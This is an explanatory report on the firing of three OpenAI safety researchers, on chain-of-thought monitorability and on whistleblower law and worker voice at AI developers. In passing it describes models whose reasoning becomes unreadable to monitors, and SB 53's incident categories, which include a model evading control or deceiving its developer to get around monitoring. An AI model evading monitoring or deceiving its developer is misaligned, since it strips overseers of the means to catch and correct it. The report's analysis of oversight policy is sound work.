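Much of Korbak's and Balesni's work concerned a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A person or a second program can read this text for signs of misbehavior. In 2025 the pair led a position paper urging developers to preserve this ability, which could be lost if a developer made a model more capable by letting it do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

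Whether a model is readable depends on its architecture, or internal design, which is among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. Someone who wants several companies to agree not to build unreadable models therefore has to discuss architecture with outsiders, which every one of those companies wants to avoid.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI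 authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from METR, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

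METR published its findings in late August. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of a leak.

OpenAI's security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

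### What each side says

By the researchers' accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he regarded that communication as part of his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She explains in the researchers' open letter that she was given access to the inbox for recruiting and later asked to have that access removed, but the IT department failed to do it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes its actual objection harder to identify.

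In the week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had no motive to, because the article damaged their own attempt to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. They wrote that they had followed the rules as they then stood, but that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still making up its policies as it went along. They urged OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to bring in outside assessors, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

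In public posts, Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI said in a 9 October statement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter's points on monitorability and outside assessors. The company also told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It later spoke of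 a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, which written rules they broke, or whether its investigators found the source of the leak. The letter mentions a rumour inside the company about a board-level memo that somebody shared. The researchers say nobody asked them about the rumour and that it is based on a mistake.

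Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the reasons given for the dismissals looked like a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI had called all three in at the same hour. The leak inquiry could be a more ordinary explanation, since investigators who search several people's messages and accounts may well find a different breach by each person. But an employer looking for an excuse to dismiss three critics would also search until it found something, so the pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

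Their jobs also make the evidence hard to interpret. Korbak and Balesni had to discuss sensitive matters with outsiders, and that work brings more chances to break a confidentiality rule than a purely internal job does. A leak inquiry could therefore lead to safety researchers being fired even if nobody at the company minded their opinions.

Other staff have objected in public and kept their jobs. The researchers themselves say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow down AI development, so signing it can't have been enough to get someone fired. But Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the petition made popular, Korbak had pushed for METR to see more, and Balesni had promoted limits on a kind of model that OpenAI might want to build. A company that wanted to silence its safety staff without dismissing hundreds of people would have had reason to choose these three.

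The twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI in their letter of 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who shared safety information. Their deadline was 13 November. As of early December, OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly, and none of the three is known to have sued.

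### The case for secrecy

OpenAI has good reasons to be strict about architectures. Once a rival learns how a model works, the company can't undo the leak as it could by changing a stolen password. A competent team may need only a few sentences to learn which approach is worth trying, and that could save the team months of failed experiments.

Spying is also a threat. Weeks before the dismissals were reported, authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal. Aschenbrenner, whom many regard as an earlier victim of OpenAI's secrecy, had himself complained that the company did too little to protect its methods.

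Leaks can also make AI development less safe. If OpenAI has found a design that makes models more capable and harder to read, the worst outcome for Korbak and Balesni would be for every rival to learn of it and feel obliged to copy it. They say the article in The Information set back their work. Greenblatt denies having leaked anything, but a conversation with him could have had that result even if he meant no harm. A company also cannot let each employee decide which secrets are harmless, because even a careful person may not know what an outsider could piece together from several sources.

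Once disappearing messages have gone, the company can't check what its employee said, and the employee can't prove that it was innocent. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They are reasonable protection against hackers who steal a phone, but they don't help an employer find out whether someone gave away a design. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

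Anthropic sets a similar limit. In October it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks.

Strict rules against sharing information outside a company may also allow freer discussion inside it. A company that expects leaks will tell fewer employees what it is doing, so fewer of them will learn of anything they might object to. OpenAI says that spirited and critical debates about safety happen there every day. If so, those debates depend on management being willing to discuss sensitive plans with many employees.

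Finally, an employer that has good evidence of misconduct may be unable to publish it. The evidence might contain the secret the company wants to protect, and publishing it might expose the company to a lawsuit or the former employees to needless embarrassment. Mowshowitz, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts in his thezvi post on the dismissals that the company could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for its silence.

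### What colleagues can infer

People who still work at OpenAI can judge what is safe to say only by what they see. They saw the company dismiss three prominent critics who had worked with outsiders, and it would not explain why. They could not tell whether the three had betrayed a secret or merely annoyed an executive.

Suppose an OpenAI employee has $480,000 in unvested equity (all figures here are invented). Before October, she thought that telling METR about a concern carried a 1% risk of dismissal, so her expected loss was $4,800. Now she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that OpenAI fired her colleagues for talking to outsiders. She puts her own risk at 25% if it did, and still at 1% if it didn't. Her overall risk is therefore 9%, and her expected loss has risen ninefold to $43,200, even though she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

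Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has an obvious interest in the matter. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's staff had made no public comment on the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but so would loyalty, legal advice or the belief that the company was right.

OpenAI could do more to justify the dismissals without revealing secrets. It says its policies were clear, so it could publish the ones it accuses the three researchers of breaking. It quoted none of them in its statement of 9 October. It could also have told the researchers in writing which messages broke which rule. They had already written or read those messages, so this would have revealed nothing new to them about its technology, though it would have given them something to use in court. If that was too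 risky, an independent lawyer could have examined the evidence and reported only whether it supported the dismissals.

Clear rules would help most, because they tell people in advance what they may do. An employee who knows that she may discuss test results with METR on an approved system, but may never discuss architectures, can raise a concern about the tests without guessing whether she is allowed to. If the company then fires a colleague for describing an architecture on Signal, she can see that he did something the rules forbid. Without such rules, she may decide that the only safe course is to tell METR nothing. Mowshowitz thinks the quality of OpenAI's rules on outside contact will be an early test of its good faith, because the company would have expressed support for open dialogue whether or not it meant it.

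OpenAI set some rules for contact between employees and outside assessors on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

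Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These terms protect secrets and make the rules clearer to staff. But an employee who isn't on the list can't tell Apollo, without OpenAI knowing, that a safety test was badly run. In 2024 the signatories of the open letter asked for a way to reach outside experts anonymously.

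## Which laws protect staff who report a danger, and do they work?

An employee whose company doesn't address her concern can still take it to a government agency. If the company then fires her, her legal case depends on where she works, what her job is and, above all, what she reported.

### Dangerous but legal

The signatories of the 2024 open letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts. If no rule sets how long a developer must test a model, a researcher whose company cuts its testing has no offence to report.

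In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether any US law would have protected an OpenAI employee if he had seen the Hugging Face attack coming and warned the government. Congress has mostly passed whistleblower laws that each cover one kind of wrongdoing. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees.

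Several AI developers have federal contracts, and their staff may be a partial exception. *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (The Employment Law Group, 2026) explains that Congress extended protection to staff of defence contractors, and then to staff of all federal contractors. That law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but a court might decide that the danger has to be connected with the contract.

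The main laws differ in whom they protect and whether they cover a danger that breaks no other law.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's staff rules (California) | Employees who handle the risk of serious AI incidents | Yes, if it is catastrophic | In force |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | No | In force |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Yes | In force |
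| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, shareholders, directors and others | Mostly no | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| UK whistleblower law | Employees and many other workers | Yes | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes | Proposed |

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model escaping control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe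 materially more likely.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53's own rules on safety and transparency.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

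This excludes many real dangers. If a chatbot drove hundreds of users into mental health crises one at a time, there would be no single incident. The danger test also would not have been much help to the senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the few weeks before she was fired. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

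Reporting a violation of SB 53 itself may be easier. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so skipping a test that the framework requires is now illegal. An employee who reports this doesn't have to estimate how many people might die. She also doesn't have to be a covered employee, because California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a violation of the law to a manager or a government agency, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of its own rules.

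A framework therefore gives all of a large developer's California staff some protection, but only when they report that the company broke a promise in it. If the company amends the framework to remove a promise before acting against it, staff have no broken promise to report, although the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Under the new rules in SB 53, a covered employee can take her concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside assessors such as METR aren't on the list. An employee who gives an assessor evidence she could safely give the Attorney General may have no protection under the law.

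Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who reported on the investigation every month. Every quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. If a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, a quarterly update could reach the directors after the release. OpenAI said in its announced policy only that the board's audit committee may hear of some reports.

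### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments made fewer people eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An earlier draft also covered unpaid advisers and some contractors, who are usually easier to dismiss than staff.

The definition also leaves out many of the people best placed to notice a problem. An engineer who trains a model may notice before any safety tester that the model is hiding its actions. If the company has broken no rule, the engineer must rely on a covered colleague to pass on the warning. The employer writes the job descriptions, so it could argue that someone who spends only part of her time on safety isn't covered.

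Politics helps explain the narrow scope. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill whose mandates critics considered heavy-handed (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). Lawmakers who wanted the new bill signed had good reason to ask for less. The Legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

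A narrow law also limits abuse and false alarms. Firing an employee who has made a protected report is legally risky, even if she is bad at her job. If any of several thousand employees could get this protection by predicting a disaster, some would do so when they expected a poor performance review. Staff whose job is to assess dangers are also less likely to mistake a strange test result for a catastrophe.

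These reasons support requiring evidence more than they support excluding engineers. California's general whistleblower law already covers every employee who reports a legal violation, with the same burden of proof as SB 53, and employers have coped with it. Limiting who may receive a report is easier to defend, because a newspaper might publish a model's architecture, which the Attorney General can keep secret. SB 53 also exempts staff reports from California's public records law.

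Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomes its secure channel, its protection for internal reports and its duty to post workers' rights in the workplace. Protecting internal reports matters because most people would rather tell a manager than the Attorney General.

### A researcher's case under SB 53

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a large developer in San Francisco tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. A new model solves several steps that no earlier model had solved. She thinks the result puts it above the threshold at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards before release. Her manager calls the result noise and keeps the release date. She writes to the head of safety, who is also above her in the company. Six weeks later the company fires her, citing "poor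 collaboration".

She was covered because assessing this risk was her job. A colleague who had noticed the same thing while improving the model's chemistry skills would probably not be covered.

Her report counts because she made it to the head of safety, who had authority over her. It would not count if she had only sent the result to a friend at METR.

She needs reasonable cause to believe that the model creates a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and that the help it gives goes beyond what is already public. She doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. Reporting a breach of the framework would be simpler if the threshold is clear enough for her to show that the model crossed it. She should keep a record of her reasons, without taking company secrets home.

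**Did the report contribute to her dismissal?** She has to show that it probably did, though it need not have been the only reason. A message from her manager calling her "a problem for the launch" would help, as would good reviews up to the week of the report. Using the anonymous channel would have made retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because the company could say it didn't know who had complained.

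**Would the company have fired her anyway?** If she proves her part of the case, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons, which is much harder than showing that it probably would have. A vague complaint about collaboration would be unlikely to meet that standard. A leak of the model's architecture might, if the company had fired other people for the same thing. OpenAI, for example, gave mishandled information as its reason for the October 2026 dismissals.

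Before the trial, she can ask a judge for a temporary order, which might put her back on the payroll. She needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If her shares vest at $40,000 a month and the case takes a year, the order could save her $480,000 that she would otherwise have to seek as damages. If she wins, the court may also make the company pay her lawyers.

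In the earlier example, an employee with $480,000 in unvested equity and a one-in-four chance of dismissal had an expected loss of $120,000 from speaking up. If she now expects to recover the equity in half of such cases, her expected loss falls to $60,000, plus the expense and stress of a lawsuit. SB 53 therefore reduces her expected loss, but the size of the reduction depends on how well she can prove her case.

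Under California's SB 53, a judge can order a company to take back an employee who warned about a model, but the company can still release and sell that model. Only the Attorney General can sue the developer for breaking its safety framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 also doesn't prevent the company from sending the employee's dispute to a private arbitrator if she agreed to arbitration when she joined.

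The Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of staff reports every year from 2027. The summaries should show how often staff use the law, but probably not how many were too scared to report.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

If the danger is serious but not catastrophic, an employee in New York has a better claim. The state's general whistleblower law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is being broken. It covers reports to a supervisor or a public body, though staff usually have to try to tell their employer before going to the government. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers, leaves staff protection to this general law. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered such dangers since January 2025, when amendments passed in 2024 took effect.

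UK law sets an even lower threshold. A worker can report a likely danger to the health or safety of any individual if she reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. This should help staff at Google DeepMind in London, but the UK has no dedicated AI regulator, so they may not know whom to tell outside the company. The law protects disclosures to the press only under strict conditions.

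The EU's whistleblower directive generally protects reports of breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale threats to public safety. An employee who can show that her company failed in this duty can therefore be protected even if no law prohibits the particular danger she reported.

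The directive also protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and directors. An outvoted director or a small investor who learns about a breach through work could use it. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Staff may instead go straight to the authorities, and they can report publicly if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent.

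The rules on proof favour employees as well. If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. The directive also protects a person who had to reveal a trade secret to expose a breach.

The AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe, but this doesn't give their California staff European employment rights. A researcher in San Francisco can use the European Commission's anonymous reporting tool for the AI Act, but if her employer identifies and fires her, she will probably have to rely on California law.

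### Agreements that silence staff

US securities law goes furthest in overriding confidentiality agreements, including at private companies. Since 2011, an SEC rule has barred anyone from using these agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 relied on this rule.

The SEC has punished other companies for similar terms. In September 2023, the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million, partly because it had required departing staff who wanted their deferred pay to confirm that they had filed no complaints with the government. The same month, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower awards. Such sums could be a minor expense for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though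 the publicity might still matter to it.

The rule concerns securities violations, so it doesn't apply just because a model is dangerous. But telling investors that a model had been tested thoroughly when it hadn't could be fraud, which an employee could report. Staff at listed companies have more protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers reports of suspected fraud to a manager as well as to the government. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. OpenAI has not yet listed, so its staff mostly have to go to the SEC to get comparable protection.

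Labour law offers less protection. The National Labor Relations Act protects non-managerial employees who act together over pay and working conditions. In 2023 the board that enforces it ruled that employers may not offer these employees severance agreements that broadly forbid criticism, but new members often reverse the board's rulings. The Act clearly protects a protest about long hours before a release, but it may not protect one about harm the model might do to people outside the company.

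### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026, he tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and as of early December it is not known to have passed.

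In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But in a 50 to 46 vote in July, the Senate did not agree to begin debating that bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators may still add the protections to the final version.

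If Congress doesn't act by early January, the bill will die and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. Support from both parties should help the bill after the change in control. President Trump may be a bigger obstacle, because he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

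The bill would protect reports, inside the company or to the government, about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The researcher in San Francisco would no longer have to consider whether 50 people might be hurt. The bill would also protect reports of security failures that could let outsiders steal AI technology. Former employees and independent contractors would have the same protection as current staff, and employers could not rely on arbitration clauses signed before the dispute.

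Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals. They point out that the standard is decades old and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. But they think the bills still don't address some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet, and they want Congress to borrow remedies from other federal whistleblower laws. Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers no rewards, which is an obvious gap.

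A broader federal law could also reduce what staff are protected for reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective. A report that a developer broke its framework is protected only if breaking it is illegal. If a federal law displaced the part of SB 53 that makes it illegal, the state's whistleblower rules could survive but cover much less.

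### How whistleblowers have fared

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to 30 people who reported wrongdoing between 1978 and 2020, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker recorded up to 58 details about each case, usually in one and a half to three hours. The cases came from 15 industries, and fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

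Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The range reflects cases with missing information. Employers unjustly fired 20% to 30% of them, and reporting harmed the careers of roughly half. At least 13% received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% had reported outside it by their last. This fits a pattern in which people report to a manager, get nowhere and look for someone more independent. SB 53 supports the early steps, but not a final report to a journalist. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives, although a third or more also held a grudge. An employer will probably bring up a grudge in court, even though it doesn't make the report wrong.

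Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40%. Laws against retaliation address only the fear. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would have gained little from job protection if the executives were going to ship on time anyway.

These figures are weak evidence about what happens to a typical whistleblower. The lists contain famous cases in which the report eventually had an effect, so they are unlikely to include someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem or whom everyone ignored. Retaliation can make a case famous, so the true rate of retaliation could be lower. The selection of famous cases probably also explains why only 13% sought anonymity. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias and the small sample. They don't compare people with and without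 legal protection, so their study doesn't measure how well protection works.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, avoids part of this problem by starting with 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and tracing who exposed them. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly.

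That study also misses frauds that nobody discovered, and it covers the years around the Enron scandal, when many of today's protections were new or did not exist. Still, it supports the argument for listening to insiders, because employees exposed about as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined, even though those two had professional duties and legal powers.

### Paying people to report

Dyck and colleagues also found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where many frauds cheat the government, an employee can often sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in industries where such lawsuits were not available. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments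 that also found that rewards make people more likely to report. The review's results were mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives.

The SEC opened a reward programme for tips in 2011 and paid its first award in 2012. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker report that the programme had brought in over $4 billion in penalties by 2023. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people, who shared roughly $255 million. The ratio of awards to tips is a poor measure of how many tips were useful, because two people sent more than 14,000 of them and awards usually come years after the tip.

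The volume of tips is still a problem. Beri and Baker cite estimates that only 30 to 50 people sort them, and want a separate AI whistleblower office with enough staff to find the useful reports. The office could also advise people who aren't sure whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer broke the law. A bad tip about a model might do more harm than one about accounting, because it could delay a useful product or spread a secret for no reason, as well as waste an investigator's time.

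For AI staff, a percentage-based reward works only if the penalties are large. Under SB 53, 10% to 30% of the maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000 per violation. The researcher with $480,000 in unvested equity could win a reward and still lose money. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC does unless the sanctions are high enough. But even the full $1 million penalty would be less than half of what that equity would be worth after growth like Anthropic's in the year before its listing.

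A reward taken from a fine also leaves the original gap, because there is no fine to share when a developer does something dangerous but legal.

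## How have staff voice rights worked in other organisations?

Whistleblower laws protect people after they speak up. Many organisations also give staff a standing right to be heard, through seats on the board, a works council, a union, surveys or a formal channel for disagreeing with a decision. Economists have studied these rights for decades, usually by measuring their effects on wages, quitting, lawsuits or output. Hardly anyone has measured whether staff voice stops a company from selling something dangerous, so most of the findings apply to AI developers only indirectly.

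### Seats on the board

Codetermination is a legal right of employees to elect some of their company's directors or to share in decisions through a works council. Germany has the best-known version. A German stock corporation has an executive board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. In companies with 500 to 2,000 staff, employees elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger companies they elect half, but the shareholders' side can break a tie.

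The effect of worker directors is hard to measure because the companies that have them are mostly large, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, got around this problem by using a 1994 German reform. Before the reform, nearly every stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. Parliament then dropped the rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. A small company registered in July 1994 therefore had to keep its worker directors, while one registered that September never needed any.

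Jäger and colleagues compared corporations from the two years before the cutoff with those from the two years after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. Worker directors made no detectable difference to pay. The estimated effects on company pay levels were between 0.4% and 2.3%, and the simplest comparison ruled out an effect above 4%. By comparison, American unions usually raise pay by 10% to 20% (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*).

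Worker directors didn't reduce investment either. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted that workers with power over a company would end up "eating it up" and investors would stop lending to it. But the corporations with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, and produced 2% to 8% more value per worker. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, put their long-term capital stock 40% to 50% higher. Jäger and Schoefer now describe the difference in capital intensity as slight, so the safer conclusion is only that investment did not fall.

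Norwegian employees can elect a director in companies with more than 30 staff, and up to a third of the board in those with more than 50. Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and two colleagues found in 2020 that these worker directors made little or no difference to how much employees earn or how steady their pay is. Employees in companies with worker directors do earn more and have steadier pay, but mostly or entirely because those companies are larger and more unionised.

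The results from Finland are a bit more encouraging. A 1991 law gave staff a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees, and let each company negotiate the form with its staff. Many chose arrangements that shared information more than power. Jäger and Schoefer, who studied the law with Jarkko Harju, report small gains in wages and larger ones in productivity. Finnish companies also didn't keep their headcount just below 150 to escape the law, which suggests they didn't find it very burdensome.

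### Why a minority of seats changes little

Worker directors in a minority can lose every vote, so their seats matter most when the shareholder directors disagree among themselves. Suppose an AI developer has nine directors, three of them elected by staff, and those three oppose a proposal to cut a model's testing from six weeks to one. If all six shareholder directors support the cut, it passes by six votes to three. If two of them vote against it, it fails by five votes to four.

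Many German supervisory boards decide unanimously, so worker directors may have some influence that vote counts don't show. Jäger and colleagues doubt that this influence goes very far. They point to a theory in which a minority gets real authority only over matters that the owners don't care much about. Owners are likely to care about the release date of a developer's main product, so worker directors would be unlikely to have real authority over it.

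Secrecy also weakens worker directors. In Germany they have the same legal duty to the company as other directors, and revealing its secrets can be a crime. A staff-elected director who learned that management had cut the testing could object in the boardroom but could not tell the people who elected her. They would have no reason to back her with a petition or a threat to resign.

Even with more votes, worker directors may have other priorities. The staff who elect them mostly want secure jobs and good pay, which a profitable but harmful product can provide. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software designed to cheat emissions tests. Employee representatives, who held half the seats on its supervisory board, apparently knew nothing about the software. But Charles Elson and two co-authors argued that year that directors concerned mainly with employment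 had monitored management poorly.

Stronger board rights have larger effects, mostly on jobs and pay. Germany gave workers in coal, iron and steel half the board seats in 1951, and an early study cited by Jäger and colleagues found that this raised wages in those industries by 6%. In a 2018 study, Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found that companies where labour held half the board seats protected skilled staff from layoffs when their industry was doing badly. In return, those staff accepted about 3% less pay.

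The closest evidence on corporate restraint comes from Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols, who reported in 2019 that German companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to set targets for cutting emissions and to publish reports on their social impact. This is only a correlation, and setting a target is much easier than giving up a product. Still, the finding suggests that worker directors sometimes care about people outside the company.

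None of the leading American AI developers is known to have staff-elected directors. If a developer did adopt them, the German results suggest that investors would have little to fear from staff holding a minority of seats, although most of the companies in that study were small and none was in a race to build AI. The Finnish results suggest that such directors might be useful because, for example, someone who has run safety tests could ask executives about results that the other directors wouldn't know existed. None of these studies can show whether the board would then delay a release.

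### Works councils and unions

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five staff, and councils cover about 40% of the country's workers. The employer needs the council's agreement on matters such as working hours, leave schedules and the monitoring of staff. It must also consult the council before dismissing anyone. But the council has no similar power over what the company sells. At a German AI developer, the council could stop the company from using a new model to monitor engineers, but not from releasing that model to the public.

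A union negotiates with the employer over pay and conditions and can back its demands with a strike. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that unions act both as a monopoly that pushes up members' wages and as a collective voice, an idea they took from Hirschman, that lets workers fix problems they would otherwise escape by quitting. Belfield thought collective voice was the relevant role for AI staff, since most of their campaigns have not been about pay.

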